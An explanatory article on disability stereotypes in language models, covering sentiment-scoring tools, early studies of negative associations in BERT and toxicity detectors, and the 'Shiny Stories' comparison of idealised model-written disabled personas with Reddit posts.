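# Stereotypes about disability in language models: how positive framing can still be exclusionary

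## Disability, stereotypes and how language models portray people

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them for writing about other people, such as stories, short biographies, social media posts and advice about a colleague. Some of the people in that writing are disabled. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft project that tests how models treat disability, cites the World Health Organization's estimate that about 1.3 billion people, roughly 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability.

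Researchers have found that language models from 2018 and 2019 tended to link disability with unpleasant words. Newer models mostly write warmly about disabled people, and researchers now debate whether that warmth is itself a kind of stereotype.

### How a model learns to write, and how researchers question it

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text, and training adjusts it to make the true next token more probable. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate such models, the collection includes textbooks, academic papers and computer code, and web pages usually make up a large share. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow an instruction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base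 model reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including toxic ones, because prediction was its only objective. If people on the web often mention a disability and misery together, the base model will tend to do so too.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good answers. Then people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the reward model and use the comparisons directly. Much of the assistant's behaviour therefore depends on who compares the answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that a well-known early project of this kind was limited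 in part by its unrepresentative group of raters and its almost entirely English data.

Researchers often study how a finished model portrays a group by giving it a persona, an imagined individual whom the model must describe or speak as. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, for instance, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) told models to imagine being "a person with blindness" and to write a social media post introducing themselves. Other prompts used only "a person". These produce a generic persona, which studies treat as nondisabled by default, although nothing in the prompt rules out a disability. Any consistent difference between the two sets of posts then comes from the few words the researchers changed.

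Such a study can easily yield thousands of texts, so researchers tend to use a program to give each one a sentiment score, a number for how pleasant or unpleasant its wording is. Several disability studies use *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014). Hutto and Gilbert gathered more than 9,000 words, slang terms and emoticons and paid ten people to rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500, dropping those that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed too much. "Okay" scored 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. To score a text, the program looks up its words, applies five rules about grammar and emphasis, and returns one number between −1 and +1. Bombieri and colleagues count a post as positive if it scores above 0.05 and as negative if it scores below −0.05, so a mildly pleasant post falls in the same class as an extremely enthusiastic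 one.

The score measures how positive or negative the words are. "The landlord was friendly and the flat was lovely, up two flights of stairs" would score as positive, although the stairs would rule out the flat for a wheelchair user. Scoring tools can also react to disability terms themselves. *Automated Ableism* (2023) tested four sentiment services and two toxicity detectors (programs that estimate how abusive a comment is), and all six showed significant bias, scoring sentences as negative merely because they contained a disability term. A low score for a sentence about disability may therefore reflect the tool's bias rather than what the sentence says.

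### Stereotype, ableism and harm

Herold, Waller and Kushalnagar (2022), in *Applying the Stereotype Content Model to assess disability bias*, define a stereotype as a "positive or negative, generalized, and often widely shared belief" about the attributes of a group. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, explain that a stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and makes the trait a mark of genuine membership. For example, "blind people are resilient" is a compliment, but it also makes resilience part of being blind, so a blind woman who is simply frustrated with her bus company seems less genuinely blind.

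*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, and its category for stereotyping covered only negative generalisations. Under that definition, a model that praised every disabled character would not count as stereotyping them. Corvi and colleagues deliberately include positive and neutral cases. A positive stereotype is a favourable trait that someone ascribes to people because of their group, whatever the individual is like.

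Blodgett and colleagues also distinguish the usual two kinds of harm. A system does allocative harm (they write "allocational") when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for example by ranking a job applicant lower for mentioning a disability. It does representational harm when it depicts some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. A story generator does this kind of harm if its disabled characters are all hospital patients. Thirty of the 146 papers named allocative harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues think representational harm matters in its own right, because language helps to keep some groups above others.

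Flattering text fits the standard definition badly because it hardly shows disabled people in a "less favorable light". Corvi and colleagues offer a definition that can include it, in which a representational harm occurs when a text entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, meaning an ordering of groups that gives some more power, status or opportunity than others. Praise might do that, but anyone who claims it does has to show how, because kind wording is not evidence either way.

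Definitions of ableism differ similarly. Wu and Ebling's *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation* defines it as bias against persons with disabilities. Bombieri and colleagues define it more broadly, as a system of values that treats nondisabled bodies as normal and ideal. The broader definition includes well-meaning people, such as the visitor who is delighted to discover that the manager is deaf. Here, "ableism" means both prejudice or discrimination against disabled people and the norms that make nondisabled bodies and minds the standard.

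### Where the disability lies

Much of the criticism of cheerful portrayals relies on the distinction between the medical and social models of disability. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair can't get into a café because there are two steps at the door. Under the medical model, the problem is a deficit in her body, and the remedy is treatment or, failing that, her own effort. Under the social model, the problem is the steps, and a ramp would solve it without any change in her.

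Kim and colleagues base their test on the social model of disability. In their account, an environment that leaves people out, rather than a diagnosis, produces "a disabling moment". That environment may be a building, a social custom or a piece of software. Bombieri and colleagues differ slightly, saying that disability arises from the interaction between a person's impairment and society's barriers. On this view, the impairment is real and may well hurt, but it does not explain why the person is excluded.

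The two models draw attention to different things in a text. A word-based sentiment score would rate "She meets every flight of steps with a smile and amazing courage" above "The café still has no ramp", because the first is cheerful and the second is a complaint. But the first presents the steps as her problem, while the second points to something the owner could fix.

People also disagree about what to call the group. "People with disabilities" puts the person before the condition, and those who prefer it often feel that a diagnosis should not define anyone. Others prefer "disabled people" because they regard disability as part of their identity or believe that society is what disables people. Kim and colleagues report that preferences vary by community and that neither form is generally favoured. Many autistic people prefer "autistic people", and Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) use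 this term in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*. The text below uses "people with disabilities" and "disabled people" interchangeably.

### From hostile words to warm ones

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2020) tested plain sentences on Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44, and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. None of these sentences is insulting, yet a website that hid comments based on such scores would have hidden disabled people talking about themselves.

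A handful of chosen sentences can mislead, and the larger test in the same paper gave a milder result. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Reddit, replaced "he" or "she" with one of 56 phrases for people with various disabilities, and measured how much the toxicity score changed. Phrases that American guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", had almost no effect on average, raising the score by 0.007, though the effect was larger for some categories of disability than for others. Discouraged phrases, such as "an insane person", raised it by an average of 0.057.

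Hutchinson and colleagues then examined BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "a deaf person is ..." and took its ten most likely words for the blank. They then scored the sentiment of each word in the neutral sentence "A person is ...", so that the disability phrase itself would not affect the score. For most of the disability phrases, a larger share of BERT's words still scored as negative.

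The team suspected that the training text was the source, and examined a public set of online comments to see which words appeared with disability. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were labelled "toxic", against 8% of comments overall. Even after the team balanced toxic and harmless comments, words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" appeared far more often in comments that mentioned mental illness than in others. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The comments came from a dataset for building toxicity detectors, not from BERT's own training text, and the analysis covers only mental illness because the other disability types had fewer than 100 comments each.

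Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022), in *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities*, extended the search to eleven sets of word embeddings, as well as BERT and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts, which allows a kind of arithmetic with meanings. In one set, "good" plus "disabled" minus "non-disabled" gave "bad", and swapping the last two terms gave "great". BERT completed "a man has" with "changed" and "a deafblind man has" with "died".

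The average effects behind these examples are modest. The words that BERT and GPT-2 supplied scored 0.06 lower on VADER's scale from −1 to +1 when the sentence contained a disability term, and 0.01 higher when it contained a term such as "non-disabled". In the embeddings, disability terms lowered sentiment by up to 0.18, but in that same set a shift towards nondisabled terms also lowered it by 0.14. Venkit and colleagues suggest that words like "neurotypical" occur mostly in discussions of disability and so pick up the same associations. That may be right, but it still makes the embeddings weaker evidence of a gap between disabled and nondisabled people than the results from BERT and GPT-2.

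BERT and GPT-2 were released before the kind of post-training described above became routine. In *Decoding Ableism*, Li and colleagues (2024) compared three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. They found more positive sentiment in GPT-4's text about disability. They also warned that idealised portrayals could become inspiration porn, disability activists' term for presenting disabled people as admirable for being disabled, for the benefit of a nondisabled audience. Looking back on this work, Bombieri and colleagues think that efforts to remove bias from models probably explain the change. The size of the change is harder to establish than its direction, because the early studies scored single words that a model used to fill a gap, while the later ones score whole passages that it writes freely.

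More recent tests no longer find much open hostility. Kim and colleagues gave 175 prompts, a little over half of them deliberately provocative, to three post-trained models: Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Four evaluators with experience of disability judged the answers, and a fifth rater settled disputes. Overt toxicity was rare, but the raters found 23.6% of the 525 answers harmful, and 13.9% of the answers to unprovocative prompts. Among the answers that the first two raters agreed were harmful, the most common fault was stereotyping, at 42%. The project's twelve kinds of harm include "pity and glorification", so excessive praise counts as a fault. But the raters barely agreed on pity, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

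Considerate text can also carry an unflattering assumption. Park and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to simulate four people, one of them autistic, who worked on a group task and then answered interview questions. The answers tended to make the nonautistic members responsible for accommodating the autistic one, who came across as struggling and in need of understanding. A toxicity detector would find little to flag in these answers because they aren't rude, but they still cast the autistic member as someone the others must look after. GPT-4's cheerful text is an improvement on BERT's "died", at least in tone, but sentiment scores can't show whether warmer text is also fairer.

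## Idealised portrayals: what models write when they speak as disabled people

Text about a group of people can be too kind in several ways, and critics have a term for each. These are separate criticisms, so one may apply to a model when another does not.

### Idealisation, toxic positivity and overcompensation

Idealisation is portraying a group almost only through favourable traits and feelings. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for twenty short stories with a deaf character, and in every story that character is patient, creative and generous. Any one of the stories might be fine. The problem shows only across all twenty, because no deaf character is lazy, spiteful or even a little dull.

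Toxic positivity is cheerful language, sometimes only a sentence, that plays down hardship. For example, a man waits an hour in the rain because the wheelchair ramps on two buses are broken, and the chatbot writing as him says that every setback makes him stronger. Bombieri and colleagues connect the term with injustice in particular, where talk of optimism or resilience replaces an admission that somebody, here the bus company, ought to fix the problem.

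Overcompensation is making a portrayal unrealistically favourable to avoid a negative one. Suppose a chatbot describes a new accountant as competent and a bit slow to answer email. When the user adds that she is blind, the chatbot describes her as brilliant, adored by her colleagues and an example to the whole firm. Calling this overcompensation is a claim about why the portrayal is so favourable, which a flattering text alone can't establish. At a minimum, the portrayal must become more flattering when the disability is mentioned.

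### The design of *Shiny Stories*

Bombieri and colleagues gave every model the same template, which began "Imagine you are [PERSON]" and asked for a social media post "introducing yourself and [ACTIVITY]". The person was either "a person with a disability" or a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. There were six activities: sharing one of four things (experiences related to the disability, or the day's emotions, thoughts or doings), asking the community for advice, or commenting on the day's events. The researchers ran each of the 36 resulting prompts ten times, which gave 360 posts per model.

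The prompts for the generic persona, "a person", used the same activities but replaced "your disability" with "your status". This wording is odd because the prompts gave the person no status. Sixty runs of each of these six prompts produced another 360 posts per model.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B. The team ran a compressed version of Mixtral because the full one did not fit on their hardware. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 1.0 so that ten runs of a prompt would yield ten different posts. They kept the prompts bare because mentioning a job or a hospital steers the model towards that subject, and they wanted to see what topics the posts would cover without such cues.

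For comparison, the team collected posts from six Reddit forums: r/disability and one forum for each of the five conditions. Parents, doctors and scientists also write there, so the team used Mixtral to select first-person posts that explicitly mentioned the writer's own disability. Because Mixtral was right only 78% of the time, three annotators checked a random sample of the selected posts by hand, 450 from r/disability and 220 from each of the other forums, and discarded about a fifth. When all three labelled the same trial batch of 50 posts, their agreement was very high, at 0.875 out of a possible 1. About 1,250 posts remained, 352 from r/disability and between 165 and 204 from each of the other forums.

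In this procedure, the annotators could remove posts that Mixtral had wrongly accepted, but they never saw the ones it had wrongly rejected. The rule also excludes a post by a deaf woman who asks r/deaf about a film without mentioning that she is deaf. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025) concede in *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, a preliminary paper on the same data, that some of the posters may be bots or people pretending to be disabled. Forums where people go for help may also attract unhappier posts than their members would write elsewhere.

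### Model posts beside Reddit posts

The researchers scored the sentiment of every post with VADER. They then ran a classifier that had performed best in a 2022 competition on detecting signs of depression in social media text.

| Author of the posts | Positive sentiment | Signs of moderate depression | Signs of severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.72% | none | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.39% | 4.17% | none |
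| Mixtral-8x7B | between the two figures above | one post | none |
| Reddit users | about 47% | 26.26% | 20.42% |

GPT-4o-mini produced one negative post out of 360 and Gemini produced 13, while 53.06% of the Reddit posts were negative. Bombieri and colleagues rightly call this contrast stark. But nearly half of the Reddit posts were positive, so they don't support the idea that disabled people are generally miserable. They suggest only that disabled people vary more in mood than the models' personas, which were almost always positive.

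The sameness is clearest in the posts written as people with depression, which made up 60 of each model's 360 posts. GPT-4o-mini wrote only one negative post in total, so at least 59 of its 60 posts in this group sounded positive.

The classifier's results are consistent with this. In their preliminary paper, Bombieri and colleagues report that the few model posts with signs of depression all came from the personas with depression. Gemini's 4.17% is 15 posts, so a quarter of its personas with depression showed moderate signs and none showed severe ones. The Reddit posts with such signs came from all six forums. The depression forum alone can't account for them. Even if the classifier flagged all 204 posts there, it must also have flagged more than a third of the posts from the other five. The classifier can't diagnose depression, and a post by someone exhausted by a benefits office may share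 much of its vocabulary with a post by someone who is depressed. The contrast between models and people is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The team measured emotion with EmoLex, a dictionary that links words to eight emotions. Reddit users used more words linked to anger, fear, sadness and disgust, while the models used more words linked to joy, trust, surprise and anticipation. The dictionary ignores context, so "I was not happy" counts towards joy.

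The researchers then looked for the words that best distinguish the two sets of posts. They gave each word a z-score, which grows with the difference in how often the two sets use the word and with the amount of text supporting that difference. They kept words that scored above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and that also appear in EmoLex. The models' top words include "share", "community", "unique", "inclusion" and "journey", while the Reddit users' include "job", "pain", "school", "worse" and "doctor". Of the emotions attached to these distinctive words, 81.09% were positive for the models and 68.82% were negative for the Reddit users.

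Both percentages are based only on words the researchers chose because they distinguish the two sets of posts. This leaves out everything that disabled Reddit users and the models' personas have in common, so the two sets look more different than they are. The 81% figure therefore does not mean that 81% of the emotional language in the models' posts was positive.

The complete word lists, which Bombieri and colleagues print in an appendix, show that the models did write about difficulty, but in general terms. "Challenges" is among the ten most distinctive words in their posts, and "barriers", "obstacles" and "frustration" are also on the list. Reddit users wrote about more concrete matters, such as "insurance", "rent", "surgery" and "paperwork". They also often mentioned other people ("she", "he", "mom", "boss"), whereas the models more often used "everyone", "world" and "our". One of the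 few individuals in the models' posts is called Alex, a name that is their eighth most distinctive word.

That makes "toxic positivity" an imperfect label. The researchers define toxic positivity as covering up injustice with optimism, but "accessibility" and "inclusion" were far more typical of the models' posts than of the Reddit posts. One would not expect that from text that denies that society excludes disabled people. "Idealisation" is a better label because the models' posts do refer to exclusion, but only in general terms, without naming anyone responsible for it.

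Bombieri and colleagues also noticed a recurring storyline of challenge, growth and acceptance. One of Gemini's autistic personas starts with loud noises, unpleasant textures and bright lights, then turns to pride ("My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents") and ends by inviting readers to help build a more inclusive world. One of Mixtral's personas with depression can hardly get out of bed on some days, but has learned about self-care and come to admire the resilience of the human spirit. In the published excerpt of a real post on r/autism, the writer describes being overwhelmed all the time, dreading even simple tasks and feeling irritated by almost everything, but doesn't draw a lesson from it.

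The model posts that the researchers print lack unflattering confessions as well as sadness. In another pair of excerpts, a blind Reddit user recalls hating every blind classmate at school, and eventually realising that the contempt was really self-contempt. GPT-4o-mini's blind persona is "a proud member of the blind community" who shares stories with other members and finds them inspiring. The Reddit user's confession is quite insightful, and it would be out of place in any of the models' posts.

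The storyline is the least secure of these findings because the researchers identified it by reading the posts and did not count how many follow it. They also picked the excerpts themselves, and they list a fuller study of the narratives as future work. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not ask any disabled people to judge the posts.

In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten family caregivers and professionals, such as speech therapists, chat with Persona-L, a tool in which a language model plays a person with Down syndrome so that designers can learn about potential users. The participants thought the facts were mostly right, and one recognised a stepbrother's eagerness to help in the kitchen. But many found the personas too positive. "Everything is just so pleasant and nobody would say this," said one, who felt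 that the persona simplified the emotions of people with Down syndrome. Another felt that any mention of weaknesses or struggles was missing.

This is a different kind of evidence for the idealisation finding, with two reservations. Persona-L's designers built it to emphasise abilities, so some of the pleasantness came from their choices rather than from the model. The judges were also caregivers, who have their own assumptions. One said she never thought of her clients with Down syndrome, or of her brother, as good advocates for themselves. Another doubted that most people with Down syndrome could work as waiters. When a caregiver calls a flattering portrayal unrealistic, the complaint may be fair, but it may also reflect a low opinion of the people portrayed.

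### Does "overcompensation" fit?

The models' cheerfulness doesn't depend on adding a disability, such as "with blindness", to the prompt. If they were overcompensating for prejudice against disabled people, their posts should become more flattering when the prompt mentions a disability, but the generic personas were almost all positive too, with hardly a sign of depression. One of Gemini's generic personas does yoga, gets through a mountain of laundry, eats homemade pasta at sunset and calls it the "perfect ending to a perfect day".

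Other studies, none specific to disability, have found the same positivity in simulated people. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), the answers of model personas averaged 5.99 on a happiness scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.60 for real people. According to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), descriptions of invented people grow more positive as the model supplies more of the detail, and words for hardship are notably absent. Participants in *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) often identified a profile as machine-written because it seemed "too positive". *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) describes simulated group conversations as idealised and free of conflict.

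The word lists in *Shiny Stories* contain some evidence against overcompensation. Bombieri and colleagues cite "excited", "passionate" and "gratitude" as signs of an idealised picture of disability, because the models' disabled personas used these words much more than Reddit users did. But when the researchers compared the disabled personas with generic ones, all three words were more typical of the generic personas. In all three models, the disabled personas' posts also had a smaller share of words linked to joy and a larger share linked to sadness. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because EmoLex links emotions to words such as "disability", "blindness" and "depression", which a disabled persona's posts can hardly avoid. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that mentioning a disability made the posts more joyful.

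"Proud", "strength", "victory" and "determined" were more typical of the disabled personas than of the generic ones. The storyline of challenge, growth and acceptance was largely absent from the generic personas' posts, which tended to describe a single pleasant day and more often mentioned work and leisure. The disabled personas were happy to have overcome something, rather than happy about everyday pleasures such as a meal. This could be a narrower kind of overcompensation, in which the post introduces a struggle because of the disability and then adds enough strength to redeem it. That is a reasonable guess, but it concerns admiration more than cheerfulness, and the posts can't show whether an effort to avoid prejudice produced the pattern.

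Nearly every generic post already counts as positive, so the sentiment figures can't settle whether posts written as disabled people are more positive still. Average scores might have shown a difference, but the researchers report only how many posts counted as positive.

The study also lacks a fourth set of posts, by nondisabled people on Reddit. Bombieri and colleagues explain that such posts are hard to identify, since people rarely announce that they have no disability. The gap matters because a model could misrepresent disabled people more than nondisabled people by giving everyone the same cheerful voice. If, to use an invented figure, 70% of nondisabled people's posts were positive, the models' generic personas would be too cheerful by nearly 30 percentage points and their disabled personas by about 50. That would be a real fault, but not overcompensation, because the models would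 not be treating disabled people differently.

### Later models

GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral-8x7B date from 2024 or shortly before. Bombieri and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025 and the journal published it in April 2026, by which time OpenAI and Google had moved on to newer generations. The researchers warn that their results are specific to the versions they tested. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same prompts on newer models, so the evidence about newer models is indirect.

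The closest follow-up, *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (Bombieri and Rospocher, 2025), changes the task to a questionnaire. Four models filled it in as a person living in the United States, 200 times for each kind of persona. The models were GPT-4o-mini again and three newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, generic personas averaged between 7.4 and 8.06, depending on the model, while real Americans averaged 5.96. No generic persona gave a low score, which fits the models' generally positive answers.

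The disabled personas, however, were less satisfied than the generic ones in every model, with Gemma 3's averaging only 4.3. Disabled personas also tended to have less education and lower incomes. Bombieri and Rospocher give no satisfaction figure for real disabled Americans, so it is unclear whether 4.3 is too low or roughly right. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply make disabled people out to be happier than everyone else. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, which wrote very positive posts as a disabled person but gave disabled personas lower satisfaction scores than generic ones when filling in a form. The positive tone may have more to do with the kind of text, a post introducing oneself to strangers, than with any stable picture of disabled people's lives.

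A broader test suggests that the underlying habit has lasted but may have weakened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to social surveys about values, not disability, with those of real respondents. All 18 models in the main comparison, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, leaned towards the socially approved answer. On average, the models showed no clear shift in emotional softening, perhaps the measure closest to the cheerfulness of the Reddit comparison. GPT-4o-mini had the strongest lean of any listed model on both measures, so its 99.72% may well overstate how consistently positive a newer model would be.

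## Topics left out: why work and leisure go to nondisabled personas

When language models write posts as disabled people, the posts are almost as uniformly positive as the ones they write as "a person", but they tend to cover different topics. A blind persona often writes about accessibility and the blind community, while a generic persona is more likely to describe a hike. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models disproportionately associate careers and entertainment with nondisabled people. Their evidence is fairly good for hikes and home baking, but weaker for careers.

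### Markedness and topic omission

Linguists first applied the term "marked" to grammar. "Cats" is marked because it has an added -s, and "cat" is unmarked. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, also use the term for social groups. Markedness in this sense means naming a group's difference explicitly while leaving the dominant group unnamed as the default. American writers, for example, usually mention a character's race only when the character isn't white. Similarly, a newspaper might write about "a deaf architect" but never about "a hearing architect."

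A portrayal can also focus so much on the label that it leaves out other parts of the person's life. Suppose the newspaper's profile of the deaf architect is all about her deafness and leaves out her work, while its profile of her colleague is all about buildings. Topic omission means leaving ordinary parts of life, such as work or leisure, out of portrayals of one group more than of another. Identifying it requires a comparison, because every short text leaves out most of a person's life. One profile of a deaf person that doesn't mention a job isn't enough to show topic omission, but there is a problem if 15 of the newspaper's 20 profiles of hearing people mention a job and only 4 of its 20 profiles of deaf people do.

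A group can also be missing altogether, which Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) call "omission" in *Laissez-Faire Harms*. They had five models from 2023 write 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in their relationships, using prompts that didn't specify anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. They estimated each character's race from the first name. For the stories in which neither character had power over the other, they divided each racial group's share of the characters by its share of the population, so a ratio of 1 means that the two shares were equal. For racial minorities, the median ratio across the models ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, depending on the group and the kind of story, while for white characters it was about 1.25 or higher.

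Shieh and colleagues did not look at disability, and their method would be hard to extend to it because names and pronouns don't reveal whether someone is disabled. If a story never mentions a wheelchair or a hearing aid, the characters may all be nondisabled, or a character's disability may have gone unmentioned. *Shiny Stories* can't detect whether models leave out disabled people either, because all its prompts about disability include a disabled person. It can show only what else the models leave out when the prompt includes one.

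A group can appear more often in stories and still be stereotyped. Shieh and colleagues found 19 stories with a Native American character in the more powerful role, and in 18 of them that character was teaching someone an old-fashioned hobby, such as making dreamcatchers. More stories of that kind would raise the group's numbers without showing its members as people who live in the present. Similarly, a publisher could ask a chatbot to add disabled characters to a schoolbook and get a dozen who all campaign for accessibility.

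### How the word test works

To find what a model associates with a group, researchers used to count how often it used words from a list of known stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They took a published list of words that Americans associate with Black people and found that GPT-3.5 used more of them when writing as a white person than as a Black person. The list included words such as "tall" and "athletic", which the model applied to nearly everybody.

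Marked Personas measures stereotypes without a preset list of words. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" and collected 90 descriptions from each model for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. It used white as the default race and man as the default gender, then searched for the words that distinguished descriptions of every other group from those of the default. A word counted as typical of Asian women only if it distinguished their descriptions from those of both white people and men.

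Neutral, everyday words such as "good" distinguished GPT-3.5's white personas. "Culture", "heritage" and "proud" distinguished those of several other racial groups, and the words typical of nonbinary personas were mostly about gender, such as "identity" and "norms". None of the top words for any group was negative, so a search for insults would have found nothing. When the models wrote stories instead, the only words typical of the default groups, apart from explicit labels, were "town" and "shop". "Determined" and "dreams" were typical of the other groups, especially women of colour.

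The statistical test behind these results comes from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed it to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. They first tried simpler measures on speeches about abortion. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, very common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest. Rare words ranked highest when they divided the rates instead. For example, the odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, a larger ratio than for forms of "baby" (5.4), though April is not a Republican theme. They wanted a measure that gives a word a high score for a large difference only if the word occurs often enough for the difference to be trustworthy.

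An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose the models use the word "chess" 40 times when writing as generic personas and 20 times when writing as disabled ones. The two sets of posts are the same size as in *Shiny Stories*, about 192,575 tokens for the generic personas and 256,554 for the disabled ones. For simplicity, the example treats each token as a word.

1. **Add the prior.** A Dirichlet prior amounts to adding some imaginary uses of each word to both sets before comparing them. Here the prior count is 1, so 40 becomes 41 and 20 becomes 21. (Imaginary uses of the other words would change the totals slightly, and the example ignores them.) Without this step, a word that one side never used would give an infinite ratio.
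2. **Compute the odds.** The odds of a word are its uses divided by the uses of all other words. They are 41/192,535 for the generic personas and 21/256,534 for the disabled ones, so the first figure is 2.6 times the second.
3. **Take the logarithm.** The natural logarithm of 2.6 is about 0.956. On this scale, an equally strong lean towards the disabled personas would be −0.956, and no difference would be 0.
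4. **Estimate the uncertainty.** The variance of that figure is approximately 1/41 + 1/21, or 0.072. Its square root, 0.268, is the standard error, which indicates how far the figure might be off by chance.
5. **Divide.** The z-score is 0.956/0.268, or about 3.6.

If the counts had been 4 and 2, the ratio would still have been two to one, but the z-score would have been only about 1.1, and the result for chess would have been inconclusive.

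If two sets of texts did not really differ in their use of a word, chance alone would push the score past the usual threshold of 1.96, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Monroe and colleagues mention this threshold only as a familiar one, and it isn't specific to word counts. They also recommend a more informative prior, with far more imaginary uses for "the" than for "nuclear", because small differences in very common words otherwise still score too high. Cheng and colleagues use this version and base the prior on the other texts in their collection.

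### Which words mark each side

Bombieri and colleagues pooled the posts from all three models, which gave 1,080 posts by disabled personas and 1,080 by generic ones, and ran the test in both directions. As in the Reddit comparison, their main lists contain only words that EmoLex links to an emotion. These were the ten highest-scoring words on each side:

| Typical of disabled personas | z-score | Typical of generic personas | z-score |
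|---|---|---|---|
| disability | 11.45 | pop | 9.66 |
| inclusion | 9.25 | passionate | 8.07 |
| cerebral | 9.22 | gratitude | 7.45 |
| palsy | 9.21 | wait | 7.22 |
| depression | 9.19 | excited | 7.19 |
| inclusive | 7.87 | whirlwind | 7.01 |
| unique | 7.80 | related | 6.14 |
| blindness | 7.68 | status | 5.70 |
| understanding | 6.93 | relevant | 5.69 |
| accessible | 6.72 | finally | 5.68 |

Half of the words on the disabled side repeat the prompt. As expected, posts by "a person with cerebral palsy" contain "cerebral" and "palsy" more often than other posts. The rest are more informative because the prompts didn't mention inclusion or describe the personas as unique. The list also includes "struggle" (4.72) and "advocate" (4.14) further down, along with the words of pride and triumph mentioned earlier, such as "proud" (5.94) and "victory" (3.03).

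None of the top ten words on the generic side is about work or leisure, except perhaps "pop". The work and leisure words score lower and include "sunset" (4.67), "delicious" (4.28), "profession" (3.74), "productivity" (3.39), "adventure" (3.23), "dinner" (2.88), "festival" (2.32) and "career" (2.32). Two sentences in the paper's discussion attribute work and leisure to the wrong group, but the tables and the conclusion make clear which group is meant.

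"Inspire" (4.15) and "inspiration" (4.66) are on the generic side, which is surprising because critics often complain that disabled people serve as inspiration for others. Wu and Ebling's results are closer to what those critics would expect. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini expand 100 one-sentence biographies, then told the models that they had forgotten to mention that the person was, for instance, blind. "Despite" and "resilience" were typical of the revised biographies for all five kinds of disability tested, and "inspiring" was typical of GPT-4o-mini's versions for three.

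Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, but the kind of text might. A biographer can call someone inspiring, but few people describe themselves that way. When introducing themselves online, people are more likely to say they hope to inspire others or to ask for recipe inspiration. The word "inspire" in a first-person post is therefore a poor test of whether a model treats disabled people as inspirational.

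### Darker emotions

The posts also differed in emotion. For each model, Bombieri and colleagues compared the shares of emotional words in the two sets of posts. The table shows how the disabled personas' posts differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from the generic ones.

| Emotion | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | lower | lower | lower |
| Anticipation | lower | lower | lower |
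| Sadness | higher | higher | higher |
| Anger | higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Fear | no clear difference | higher | higher |
| Disgust | lower | higher | higher |
| Trust | higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Surprise | lower | no clear difference | lower |

Besides lower joy and higher sadness, the disabled personas show lower anticipation, the emotion of looking forward to something, in all three models. Words such as "forward" (5.38) and "ahead" (3.47) were typical of the generic personas. The researchers describe the overall emotional profiles as broadly similar, so these shifts are consistent but not dramatic.

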